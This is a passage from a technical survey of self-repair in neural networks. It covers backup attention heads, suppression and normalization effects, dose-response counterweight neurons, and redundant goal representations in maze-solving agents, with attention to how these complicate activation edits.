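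McGrath and colleagues repeated this for every layer and prompt, then compared each layer's contribution with how much the later layers compensated for its loss. The slope of a line fitted to these points gives the share of the lost contribution that later layers restored, and the variance explained shows how consistent the relationship was across prompts.

The relationship was most consistent at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. That figure measures how well the relationship fit the data, not how much of the loss the network recovered. The response was strongest at the middle layers, where it offset about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit. The slope was below one at every layer past layer 13, so the output did not usually recover completely.

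The results differed at both ends of the network. Removing an early layer had a large total effect but almost no direct effect, because early layers mainly supply information that later layers use. The last layers had a substantial direct effect, but few components came after them to respond to their removal.

The source of the compensation also changed with depth. After a removal in the early layers, changes in attention contributed more. By layer 22, the MLP response was the better predictor of the compensation, and at layer 23 almost all of it came from MLPs that suppressed the answer less than before. The 92% therefore mostly measures this reduced suppression and provides little evidence about the hydra effect, which involves attention layers.

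*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates these two responses in GPT-2 XL by removing retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the prompt. With ten heads removed, the other components restored 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.46 came mainly from reduced suppression by heads that normally suppress the answer, and 0.51 came from the combined response of the remaining heads and MLPs. With twenty or more heads removed, the combined response was at least twice as large as the reduction in suppression.

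The same study also tested retrieval heads that were damaged but not removed. In another model, Pythia-410M, storing the heads' weights at 4-bit precision with deliberately poor calibration left them active but reduced their contribution. Later components still compensated. This damage resembles an edit more than removal does, because an edited component usually still produces output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extends the evidence to the removal of single heads in several model families.

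### How partial repair can preserve a decision

A network does not have to recover fully for its behavior to stay the same. Suppose the maze agent prefers "left" to "right" by 2 logits, and one layer that carries the key's location contributes 3 logits to that lead. If nothing else changed, removing the layer would put "right" ahead by 1, so backup components would keep "left" ahead if they restored more than 1 of the 3 lost logits.

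Now suppose that later layers restore 70% of the lost contribution, or 2.1 logits. The removal then costs only 0.9 logits, and "left" still leads by 1.1. In general, if a component contributes d to a lead of L and later layers restore a share r of it, the remaining lead is

L − (1 − r) · d

If the agent's chosen direction leads by 2 logits and backup components restore 70% of a removed component's contribution, the agent changes direction only if that contribution was more than about 6.7 logits. The layer in the example contributed more than the entire lead, but removing it cuts the lead by less than half, so the agent still turns the same way.

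The 70% in the example comes from a language model recalling facts, and the share in a maze agent could be quite different. McGrath and colleagues also tracked the logit of a single answer, but an agent's choice depends on the difference between two logits. If the score for "right" also changed after the removal, the lead would shift by more or less than 0.9.

### Why a network would have backups

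Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups in GPT-2 small come from dropout during training, the same explanation that Nanda offered for redundant information in Othello-GPT.

The Chinchilla model showed similar behavior even though DeepMind trained it without dropout or any other method that randomly disables layers. McGrath and colleagues took this as disproving the dropout hypothesis. Their result shows that networks can develop self-repair without dropout, but not whether dropout produced the backups in GPT-2 small or makes backups more common. A researcher therefore cannot assume that an agent trained without dropout has no backups.

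It is less clear what else would produce backup components, since a network in normal use never loses a layer. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself may occasionally break a component, which would favor networks that can work without it. They also mention superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Their experiments provide no direct evidence for either explanation.

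### Finding a backup before it is needed

Backups are hard to find because removing one from an intact network has little effect. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for them by removing each candidate twice. The researcher first names a primary set S, such as the three name-movers. For every other head u, the method measures the effect of removing u while S is present, then the effect of removing u once S is gone. The score is the difference:

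score(u) = E(z_S − z_S+u) − E(z₀ − z_u)

The z terms are the model's logits: z₀ in the intact model, z_u without u, z_S without the primary set, and z_S+u without either. The function E measures the size of a change in the logits by taking the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with each word weighted by its probability in the intact model, and averaging that variance over prompts. If a removal raises every logit by the same amount, E is zero, because the model's probabilities stay the same.

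A head that matters equally with and without the primary set scores zero, however important it is. A backup gets a positive score because its effect grows once the primary set is missing. The calculation does not require knowing the right answer to any prompt.

Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups are impossible to identify from the usual measurements of individual components in an intact network. Their proof uses a simple network, which can be adapted to the maze. Let w be a push toward "left". Let q be 1 while the primary component is working and 0 after its removal. A backup has activation b, an irrelevant component has activation n, and both activations are normally 1. The logits are

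z = z_base + [q + (1 − q) · b] · w

The irrelevant component does not appear in this equation, so removing it or adjusting it slightly has no effect. The same is true of the backup in the intact network, where q is 1 and the term in brackets equals 1 whatever the value of b. Gradient-based methods therefore cannot tell the two components apart.

After the primary component is removed, q is 0 and the term in brackets equals b, which is 1, so the push toward "left" is as strong as before. Removing the backup as well eliminates the push, while removing the irrelevant component still does nothing, so only the backup now receives a positive score.

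In this construction, the removal changes whether the rest of the network uses the backup, but not the backup's own activation. A search for components that become more active after a removal would therefore miss it.

The proof covers a component's activation, its gradient and the effect of removing only that component. Other information from the intact network may still help identify backups. In GPT-2 small, the eight documented backup heads pay 5.8 times as much attention to the right name as other heads do. A researcher who already knows what name-movers do could use this difference to find likely backups without removing anything.

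### Testing the method on the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested their method on the GPT-2 small circuit. They set the heads' outputs to zero and used a single sentence template, where the margin was 2.57. Removing the three name-movers reduced it by only 0.28. They also compared joint removals with the sum of the effects of removing each head separately:

| Heads removed | Sum of separate effects | Effect of removing them together |
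|---|---|---|
| Three name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group alone reduced the margin only slightly, but removing both reduced it by almost twice the sum of the separate reductions. Even then, about half of the original margin remained, and the model scored the right name above the wrong one in 71% of cases, so other parts of the network must also support the answer.

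In the intact model, the three name-movers directly contributed 2.52 to the margin in favor of the right name. After their removal, the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, an increase of 1.11. That of the other 133 heads rose from -0.77 to 0.39, an increase of 1.16. The documented backups supplied only about half of the heads' compensation. Weaker opposition from the suppressing heads probably explains some of the rest, since their opposition also weakened in the original experiment.

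As Gong and colleagues scaled down the name-movers in steps of 25%, the backups' output grew steadily. If this holds in other networks, researchers could not avoid self-repair just by keeping an edit small.

Gong and colleagues evaluated the ranking by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Random guessing would score 0.5. Their method scored 0.941. The best of the standard methods that use only the intact model, a gradient-based estimate of each head's importance, scored 0.665.

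Despite the high AUC, only four of the eight documented backups ranked among the top eight of 141 candidates. Some of the other four heads in the top eight may be backups that the original study did not list. After removing the name-movers, Gong and colleagues held their top eight heads at their original outputs, so those heads could not respond to the removal. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they held the documented eight fixed instead.

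The comparison with methods that use only the intact model is also somewhat uneven. Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name-movers and looking for heads with large direct effects, so any method that compares the model before and after this removal has an advantage. Simply ranking heads by the change in their direct effect gave an even higher AUC, 0.971.

Gong and colleagues therefore built another reference list using only the intact model. They looked for heads that read and copy names as the name-movers do but contribute little to the answer, and found five, three of them on the original list. The method recovered these five with an AUC of 0.983, while removing heads one at a time gave 0.444, so the advantage over single removals does not depend on how the original study chose its labels.

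But some methods that use only the intact model do nearly as well. Ranking heads by how closely their output strength varied with that of the name-movers gave an AUC of 0.93 on the original list. However, when Gong and colleagues removed that ranking's top eight heads along with the name-movers, the result was less similar to removing the documented backups than when they removed their own selection of heads. A head's activity can suggest that it is a backup, but a removal is needed to confirm what it does.

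### Is the response specific to what was removed?

A large disturbance might activate the same heads regardless of which components a researcher removes. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets that resembled the name-movers in their depth in the network and in how much their removal reduced the margin and changed the model's overall output. They reran the method with each of the 16 closest matches as the primary set.

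On new prompts, the mismatched sets recovered the documented backups with an average AUC of about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing, while the true name-movers still gave about 0.94. The size of the disturbance therefore does not explain why the backups respond. Adding unrelated heads to the correct primary set also lowered the AUC, to 0.92 with one extra head and 0.74 with four.

A vision model that combines attention with another type of layer provides similar evidence. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing a block of the network with making a random change of the same size, and finds that the compensation depends on what the block had computed.

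A random change of equal size is a useful comparison when testing an edit, but it may not trigger the backups that a targeted edit does. If the random change alters behavior more than the edit does, the network may have a backup for the edited information, so the result does not necessarily mean that the information is unimportant.

### Results beyond the name task

There is less evidence outside this circuit, because no other model has a comparable list of documented backups. Gong and colleagues first tested four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, including the name-movers, using three forms of prompt for each. After removing a group, they prevented one remaining head at a time from responding and measured how much further performance fell. Their score agreed in direction with this measure in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12, so the score is a weak guide to how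 much repair an individual head performs.

Gong and colleagues also tested eight models from six other families, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. The primary set in each model was its four strongest induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. The researchers removed these heads along with ten heads that their method selected, then measured how much worse the model became at predicting repeated sequences.

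In all eight models, this did more damage than removing the primary set with ten random heads. The ratio of damage ranged from 1.9 in the smallest model to 22 in Qwen2.5-7B, and averaged 6.7 across families. The standard gradient-based method, which does not compare the model before and after a removal, averaged 6.9, so the large advantage on the name task did not carry over to this test.

A drop in performance after removing a head is also an imperfect sign that the head is a backup. With the name-movers and the documented backups removed, GPT-2 small still chose the right name 71% of the time. Removing the name-movers and the gradient-based method's top eight heads instead reduced this to 18%, although none of the eight was on the documented list. A head may be essential to a task without being a backup for the primary set. The results on other models therefore show that the method finds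 important heads, but they are weaker evidence that those heads are backups.

The method requires the researcher to already know which components to put in the primary set. In the maze, it could help find what takes over when a known record of the key's location is removed, but it would not find that record.

### Repairing an answer and repairing a world state

These experiments all measure the repair of an output, such as the score for "Mary" or "baseball". None measures whether the network restores a world state that a researcher has changed. Suppose an edit changes the key's recorded location in the maze from left to right. Later heads might restore the score for "left" without changing the record, so a probe would still read "right" while the agent walked left. Alternatively, later layers might restore the record itself. The agent would walk left in this case too, but the probe would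 read "left" again.

Most of the experiments remove a signal without supplying a definite alternative. The Chinchilla experiment comes closer to an edit because it inserts activations from prompts about other facts. But McGrath and colleagues tracked only the original answer's logit, so their measurements don't show whether the model also resisted the answer that the inserted activations supported.

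A backup's effect after an edit may depend on where it gets its information. The backup name-movers can recover "Mary" because removing the name-movers at the final position leaves the name available at its original position in the sentence. If a researcher changed the representation of "Mary" at every position from which the backups could recover it, the backups would presumably pass on the new name. In the maze, a backup that reads the key's location from the picture would counteract an edit made later in the network, while one that reads the edited record would help the edit change the agent's behavior.

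McGrath and colleagues suggested that later attention layers might restore missing features as well as the answer's logit. They said that distinguishing this from restoring the logit alone would take more detailed experiments with several removals, and they listed a hydra effect for features among their open questions.

The Othello experiments showed a represented state returning after an edit, but they did not establish whether later layers had responded to the edit. There still seems to be no direct test of this.

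Garg and Beck provide the closest later evidence, from tests on prompts with damaged words or numbers. In their small arithmetic model, the more closely the activations at the final position aligned with those from the undamaged prompt, the more likely the model was to answer correctly. At a fixed level of damage, this alignment separated correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.95. In larger language models, a trained probe captured information about success that alignment alone did not.

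These results are consistent with the network restoring an internal state, but they do not establish it, because some prompts may have been less disrupted from the start. In the language models, a probe on the activations after the first block predicted failure with an average AUC of 0.78, before most of the network could respond to the disruption.

Researchers could test this directly by adapting the compensatory-effect calculation to use the direction a probe reads for a world state instead of the direction that raises an answer's logit. In the maze, they would edit the key's location at one layer, then measure how much each later layer writes toward the original location, "key on the left", with and without the edit. An increase after the edit would be evidence that the network was repairing its record of the key. If the later layers wrote the same amount in both runs, any return of the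 original location would have to come from their normal behavior.

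## Standing opposition and rescaling that look like repair

A later component's output can shift toward the original answer after an intervention without the component taking over any function. The component may lower that answer's score in every normal run, and lower it less once the intervention removes the signal it opposes. The score can also recover because the network rescales its activations just before computing the logits. Either effect can look like repair when a researcher compares only the outputs before and after the intervention, but both affect an edit differently than a backup component would.

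### Erasure and self-repair

McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with two toy networks. A component x normally equals the input u, a second component f responds to it, and the output is their sum:

y = x + f(x, u)

A researcher sets x to zero and finds that y stays the same. Two functions would produce this result:

- erasure: f = −x, so the second component always cancels the first and the output is 0 in both runs;
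- self-repair: f = 0 when x = u, and f = u otherwise, so the second component does nothing until x changes, and the output is u in both runs.

In the erasure network, x had no effect on the output to begin with, while in the self-repair network it supplied the whole output until the researcher removed it. An ordinary run is enough to tell the networks apart, because f equals −u in the erasure network and 0 in the self-repair network.

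In real networks, a later component usually erases only part of an earlier one's output. Suppose an early component adds 1 logit to an answer and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early component eliminates both contributions, so the score falls by 0.3 rather than 1, and the 0.7 difference looks like repair. If an edit instead reverses the early component's output from 1 to −1, the later component adds 0.7 instead of subtracting it, and the total goes from 0.3 to −0.3.

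The later component weakens the edit, but it had weakened the original signal by the same proportion, so the output still reverses. Partial erasure can make an edit look small, but an override also requires another source that still pushes the output toward the original answer.

### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes an attention head in GPT-2 small that lowers the logit of whichever token the model currently favors. In the name task, the head reads the signal for "Mary" that the name-movers have written, attends back to "Mary" in the sentence and lowers its logit. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* reports that such heads attend about equally to both names once a neutral baseline replaces the signal. Removing the name-movers therefore also removes much of the opposition to "Mary".

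Weaker suppression can restore only as much of the answer's score as the suppressing heads normally remove, unless those heads begin to raise the score. In GPT-2 XL, they normally lower the right name's score by 0.41 logits, and removing ten retrieval heads reduced that suppression by 0.32 logits.

A maze agent might have a similar component that lowers the score of whichever turn scores highest. If an edit made "right" the highest-scoring turn, the component would start to lower the score of "right". This extrapolates from language models, but it shows how a component with no information about the key could work against an edit to the key's location.

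### Removing single heads on ordinary text

The name task and factual prompts are narrow tests. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in general text, using models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and LLaMA families and up to a million tokens per model. They applied resample ablation to one attention head at a time and compared the change in the right next token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect (DE):

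self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

If a head contributes 0.5 logits to the correct token and removing the head lowers that token's score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Because a single head matters on few tokens, Rushing and Nanda averaged over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair in all the model families, but on average it did not fully make up for the lost effect. The amount of self-repair also varied greatly between tokens. Removing the same head could lower the right token's score by the head's whole direct effect in one case and by almost nothing in another, and sometimes the score rose. For one head in Pythia-410M, the size of its direct effect had no clear relation to what happened after its removal. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single mechanism.

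An average repair rate therefore doesn't reliably predict how much the network will repair after a particular edit. If later layers in a maze agent restored 70% of a lost signal on average, they might still restore none of it in one maze and all of it in another.

### Rescaling by the final normalization

Some heads in the last layer also appeared to be repaired, even in models where no other head or MLP comes after them. The cause was the final normalization, which divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to its length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it tends to shorten the stream. The network then divides by a smaller factor, S′, and everything that remains counts for more. For a head in the last layer of such a model, the change in the right token's logit is

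Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Rescaling adds 0.2 to the original logit, and removing the head's rescaled contribution subtracts 0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output.

The type of ablation affects how often this happens. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens after resample ablation, 99% after mean ablation and 100% after zero ablation. Setting another head to zero sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head had been supporting it.

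Across many layers, the rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough. They had to limit each token's share to between 0% and 100%, because a few extreme values would otherwise have dominated the average. A similar average could arise if the rescaling offset the entire effect on 30% of tokens and none of it on the rest. The paper also describes the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

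Rescaling can make an edit look weaker than it was, but it matters less for an agent's choice. It multiplies every remaining contribution by the same positive number, so it cannot change which of two answers scores higher, except through a fixed bias in the final layer. It therefore cannot turn the maze agent back to the left.

### Neurons that stop erasing

Another part of the repair came from individual MLP neurons. Rushing and Nanda removed a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and looked for the neuron that compensated most on each token. That neuron had usually been lowering the right token's score, and lowered it less once the head was gone. The layer as a whole nearly always raised the right token's score, so measuring only whole layers would have hidden this opposition.

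A few neurons had large effects. Each layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet after the removal of one head, the single most active neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the important neurons changed from one text to another, so a researcher cannot find them on one input and assume the same ones will respond on the next. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined. About 40% of the neurons in a layer also changed slightly, in directions that mostly cancelled out.

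### Every intervention as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that much of this apparent disorder follows one rule. They asked four instruction-tuned models to judge short factual statements as true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, they identified one or two neurons, which they called the core, that supported the right verdict on both true and false statements.

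They then placed every possible replacement for a core neuron's activation on a single scale. Let a be its activation on the original statement, a′ its activation on the partner, and m the midpoint between them. Replacing the activation with a value v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

The original activation has a dose of +1, the midpoint 0, and the partner's activation −1. A dose below −1 pushes further toward the opposite verdict than the partner statement does, so it lies outside the natural range for that pair.

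On this scale, setting a neuron to zero may do much more than remove its signal. Suppose a neuron in the maze agent has an activation of 5 when the key is on the left and 3 when it is on the right. The midpoint is 4, so zero has a dose of 2(4 − 0) / (3 − 5) = −4, which is four times as far from the midpoint as a real key on the right. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the comparison set is balanced, but not for every pair. With resample ablation, the dose depends on which other input the researcher draws. These differences in dose may explain some of the disagreement between ablation studies.

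At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much various later units, mostly single neurons, supported the original verdict. They replaced a unit's activation with the one it had on the partner statement, where the core had received the corresponding dose, and recorded how far the margin for the original verdict fell. This support, E, is negative if the unit opposes the verdict. They propose that it changes along a straight line:

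E = own + γ · λ

"Own" is the unit's support at dose 0, and γ is how strongly its support depends on the core. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, because its support for the original verdict grows as the core's signal weakens, while a unit with a positive γ is a relay, which passes on the core's signal.

Of 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. These proportions apply only to this group, which the researchers selected because the units' weights raise or lower the scores of words such as "true" and "fake". The count also makes the law look more exact than it is, because a unit qualified by its slope even if its measurements lay far from the line. In fits with a single intercept for both kinds of statement, the line explained 99% of the variance for some qualifying units but only 7% for another.

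The predictions for new doses are better evidence. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1, with a separate intercept for each kind of statement, predicted the results at +½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each unit's response range. Most units' responses leveled off past −1, so the researchers claim the law only for the natural range.

Units whose input weights aligned more closely with what the core writes tended to respond more strongly, as measured by slope, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The alignment does not show whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay, and it correlated with the unit's effect in the intact model about as well as with the slope. Before making an edit, a researcher could still use the alignment to list the units most likely to respond.

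Normalization explained little of this response. The researchers checked one prominent counterweight in each of three models, and rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in its support. This is compatible with the 30% Rushing and Nanda reported, because removing a signal tends to shorten the residual stream, but swapping it for its opposite may not. Ahmad and colleagues say their figure does not apply to deletions.

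### What a swapped signal meets

An edit replaces a signal with a different one, so it corresponds to a dose near −1. Under the law, deleting the core's signal raises a counterweight's support for the original verdict by the size of γ, and swapping the signal raises that support by twice as much. Opposition to an edit should therefore be stronger than a deletion experiment suggests.

For each model, the table shows the total margin for the right verdict and the support from one counterweight. Each figure, in logits, is the sum of the results for true and false statements.

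| Model | Margin, intact | Margin, full swap | Counterweight, intact | Counterweight, full swap | Counterweight, dose −7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.8 | 3.7 | −0.10 | +0.04 | +0.25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.5 | 4.4 | −2.1 | +1.1 | +3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8 | 8.5 | −5.7 | −1.0 | +8.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 11.6 | 5.0 | −1.5 | +0.1 | +3.2 |

Qwen's counterweight neuron has the largest range, from −5.7 to +8.7, but most of that range lies outside natural conditions. After a full swap, the neuron still opposed the original verdict by 1.0. It supported the verdict only at doses of −3, −5 and −7 (by 6.2, 8.4 and 8.7 respectively), which push the core further than any partner statement does. Within the natural range, it resisted the swap only by opposing the original verdict less.

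Gemma's counterweight did reverse direction within the natural range. In a check on 50 pairs, replacing that neuron's activation after a full swap lowered the remaining margin by 31% for true statements and 22% for false ones. The same test on Llama's counterweight lowered the margin for true statements by less than 2%, so how much a single counterweight matters varies widely between models.

After a full swap of the core, all four models still favored the right verdict on average. The margin had fallen by more than half, but a researcher who recorded only the verdicts would have reported a null result. Counterweights are probably not the main reason the models still favored the right verdict. If the margin changes steadily with the dose, its value without any signal from the core is halfway between the intact and swapped values. That halfway point is more than 70% of the intact margin in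 each model, so most of the support for the verdict came from outside the core.

In this invented maze example, a counterweight and unedited copies of the key's location combine to defeat an edit. The edited record adds 4 to the lead for "left" at dose +1 and subtracts 4 at dose −1. The counterweight opposes it with a strength of 1.5, and the copies always add 3.

| Dose | Edited record | Counterweight | Unedited copies | Lead for "left" | Lead with the counterweight held at −1.5 |
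|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (normal) | 4 | −1.5 | 3 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0 (removed) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| −1 (swapped) | −4 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 | −2.5 |

The swap would make the agent turn right if the counterweight kept its normal output. When the counterweight responds, "left" stays ahead by 0.5, and the result is an override. Without the unedited copies, "left" would trail by 2.5 after the swap even if the counterweight responded, and the agent would turn right.

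### Dormant backups or standing opposition

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that nothing switches on after an ablation, because the connection that produces the response is already present in the intact network. They draw the same conclusion about the seven counterweights they identified among the ten heads they could test in the name task. Research on backup components instead describes some of these heads as dormant until another head fails.

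Fitting a straight line cannot settle this disagreement. Suppose a backup contributes nothing in the intact network and grows steadily as the main signal fades, with own = 1 and γ = −1. Its support is 0 at dose +1, 1 at dose 0 and 2 at dose −1. Under the law it counts as a counterweight, although it opposes nothing in a normal run. A researcher has to check its support at dose +1 to distinguish it from a component that was already opposing the answer. At that dose, several of the counterweights in Llama had almost no effect in either direction. The steady growth that Gong and colleagues saw in the backup name-movers fits both descriptions.

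The law is still evidence against a sudden switch. If a component responded only once the signal fell below some threshold, its support would stay flat and then jump. The difference matters for small edits, which could leave the signal above a threshold and trigger no response, but would still cause a small response in a component that responds linearly.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* offers a more direct comparison. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues first removed the retrieval heads completely. In a second test, they removed the retrieval heads' signal only from the input to selected later heads, while every other component still received it. Suppressing heads opposed the answer less in both tests. Backup heads supported the answer more after the complete removal, but in the second test their average support barely changed or fell slightly.

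The suppressing heads thus seem to respond to the retrieved name itself, and the backup heads to some wider change that follows when the retrieval heads stop working. This is good evidence for two mechanisms, but it does not refute the dose law, which describes a component's total response, including any part that passes through other components.

The balance between the two also differs between models. The researchers removed signals of roughly equal size from six Pythia models and measured what each group of components restored, in logits:

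| Model | Signal removed | Restored by suppressing heads | Restored by other heads | Restored by MLPs and normalization | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.04 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

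A negative loss means that the right name had a larger lead after the removal than before it. Released suppression restored most of the lead in the smallest model, and other heads restored nearly all of it in the next two. In the three largest models, neither restored much.

The column for other heads may include heads that normally oppose the answer as well as dormant backups, because Gupta and colleagues counted only two suppressing heads in each model. The column also adds up responses that may cancel each other. In the 12B model, other heads restored a net 0.07 logits, but preventing a selected group of them from responding increased the loss by 0.30.

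Standing opposition explains why late MLPs in the Chinchilla model suppressed an answer less after an attention layer was removed, but not how a head with little effect in a normal run can supply the right name when other heads are missing. Rushing and Nanda found that the backup name-movers move names in some ordinary text. The backups also began to move names in the name task when they received the residual stream that the main name-movers normally read. They appear to be able to move names but not to do so when earlier heads already have.

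The two mechanisms should respond differently to an edit. A backup should support the edited state if the researcher has also edited the backup's source of information. A counterweight responds to the signal that the edit inserted, so it should oppose the edited state however many copies the researcher changes, just as it would have opposed the original state.

### Why training might produce this

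McGrath and colleagues suggest that training itself sometimes breaks components, which they call "natural dropout", but this remains a conjecture. Even if true, it would explain backups better than counterweights, because counterweights lower the correct answer's score when nothing is broken.

Suppression may instead correct an excess in the margin between the right name and the wrong one. Gupta and colleagues tracked this margin by applying the unembedding after each layer. In the four smaller Pythia models, it rose above its final value and then fell, and these models tended to have stronger suppression. Across training checkpoints, the excess and the suppression broadly rose and fell together, but this is only a correlation because the researchers did not intervene in training. The excess also disappeared when they compared the right name with the average of all other tokens rather than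 the wrong name.

Rushing and Nanda propose that many layers work by iterative inference, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and each of these layers reduces the remaining error. If an early head fails to move a name, that error remains for a later head with the same ability to correct. In support, they found that adding some heads' own output to their input made those heads contribute less, and adding more reduced the contribution further. But they note that some basic heads, such as those that continue repeated sequences, do not seem to be repaired. Other tasks depend on specialized heads acting in a fixed order, which fits the proposal poorly.

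The counterweights are present before instruction tuning. Ahmad and colleagues found that the same neurons responded in the base versions of all four models, which had only been pretrained. In three of the four families, these neurons restored a larger share of the lost margin in the base model than in the tuned one.

None of these explanations requires a network to be trying to protect its beliefs. Rushing and Nanda write that they first assumed models were repairing themselves intentionally, then found that part of the effect came from the arithmetic of normalization. Ablations also put a network into states that perhaps no input would produce, and training does not select for any particular response to those states. The counterweights are even harder to reconcile with protection, because the neuron in Qwen that counteracts a swapped verdict also subtracts 5.7 logits from the correct verdict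 in unedited runs.

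## Redundant state in trained agents

Most of the networks described so far predict the next word or move, and researchers usually examined one prediction at a time. An agent acts, observes the result and acts again, so it may run its network many times before it reaches a fork. Some agents also carry activations from one step to the next as memory. An edit that survives every layer at one step can therefore disappear before it affects the agent's choice.

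### Eleven channels for one piece of cheese

The agent that Mini and colleagues studied receives a picture of the whole maze at every step, then moves in one of four directions or stays put. Its network has 15 convolutional layers, which process the picture as a grid and roughly preserve where things are. About halfway through, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid covering the maze. The researchers inspected these grids for mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels that tracked its location.

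The agent's representation of its goal is called redundant because many channels track the same location. The term does not imply that the other channels would take over if one failed.

One experiment tested whether the agent uses these channels by replacing the activations in all 11 with those from another maze. When the other maze had its cheese in a different place, this changed the agent's most likely action in 40% of cases at the square where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner split. When the cheese was in the same place, the action changed in 11% of cases, so the channels also carry some information besides the cheese's location.

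The edit did not necessarily fail in the other 60%, because moving the cheese doesn't always change which way the agent should turn, and the agent doesn't always head for the cheese. Even without edits, it reached the real cheese in only 71.4% of the mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner.

The researchers also wrote new locations by hand. They either set one activation in a single channel to 5.5 at the target square, or set one activation in each of the 11 channels to 1.0. For each target, they took the probability π that the agent would make each correct move on the direct path, and combined the n moves into a geometric mean:

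P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₙ)^(1/n)

An agent that makes three correct moves with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, for example, has a P of 0.6. Averaged over the squares of 13 × 13 mazes, P was 0.647 for the one-channel edit and 0.695 for the 11-channel edit. This difference compounds over a path. If the probability of a correct move were P at every step, the chance of making no wrong move in ten steps would rise from about 1.3% to 2.6%.

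Even the 11-channel edit worked less well than real cheese on the target square, which Mini and colleagues take as a sign of further copies. The layers run in sequence and the agent has no memory, so everything it sees must pass through the 128 channels at this stage. Any further copies are therefore probably in the other 117 channels. But the edits may also have been poor imitations of cheese, since a single high activation might not resemble the pattern that real cheese produces.

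The researchers removed the cheese from the mazes for this comparison, so no other channel held a competing location. The gap between the edits and real cheese therefore does not measure how often an original record overrides an edited one. In some mazes with cheese, the one-channel edit led the agent to the edited location and away from the cheese, so the original record does not always override the edited one.

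Some failures probably had nothing to do with surviving copies. When the researchers inserted activations from mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the agent mostly went to the top right instead. Real cheese far from the top right often fails to attract this agent too. An edit could therefore change the recorded location without changing the agent's route, so it is better to compare the edit's effect with that of moving the real object than to expect the agent to follow every edit.

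### Removing a fact and adding one

Mini and colleagues also recorded all 128 channels in the same maze with and without cheese, and took the difference. Subtracting this difference during a run made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, and in some mazes it had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding it did not change how strongly the agent sought the cheese.

They built a similar vector for the top-right corner by comparing each maze with a version that had an open path to a higher corner square. Adding this vector drew the agent toward the corner. Subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there, even though the agent pursues that corner in many mazes. One possible reason is that the vector encodes the newly opened path and little of what draws the agent to the corner in an ordinary maze.

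In the maze-solving transformers, adding a connection to the world model worked better than removing one. Spies and colleagues made both edits after the first layer, at every separator token in the maze description. They tested each connection in 200 mazes and counted only the mazes that the network had solved before the edit.

In the network that failed every removal test, edits that added a connection worked in 35% of cases, even though the network could not have handled the same connection if the prompt had included it. An edit can therefore produce behavior that no change to the input would, so the effect of actually changing the input is a less reliable standard for judging edits here than in the cheese maze.

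Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. Redundancy could also explain why removing a connection works less well than adding one. The text description lists every open connection but no walls. After a researcher removes a connection's feature at the separators, later attention heads can still read the two cells it joins from the text. An added connection contradicts nothing in the text. If this is right, removals should work better when researchers also block later heads from reading those two cells.

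The cheese results fit this explanation, because the subtraction covered every channel at its layer and so affected every copy there. But the two experiments used very different networks and measures, so the results do not confirm it.

### Plans in an agent with memory

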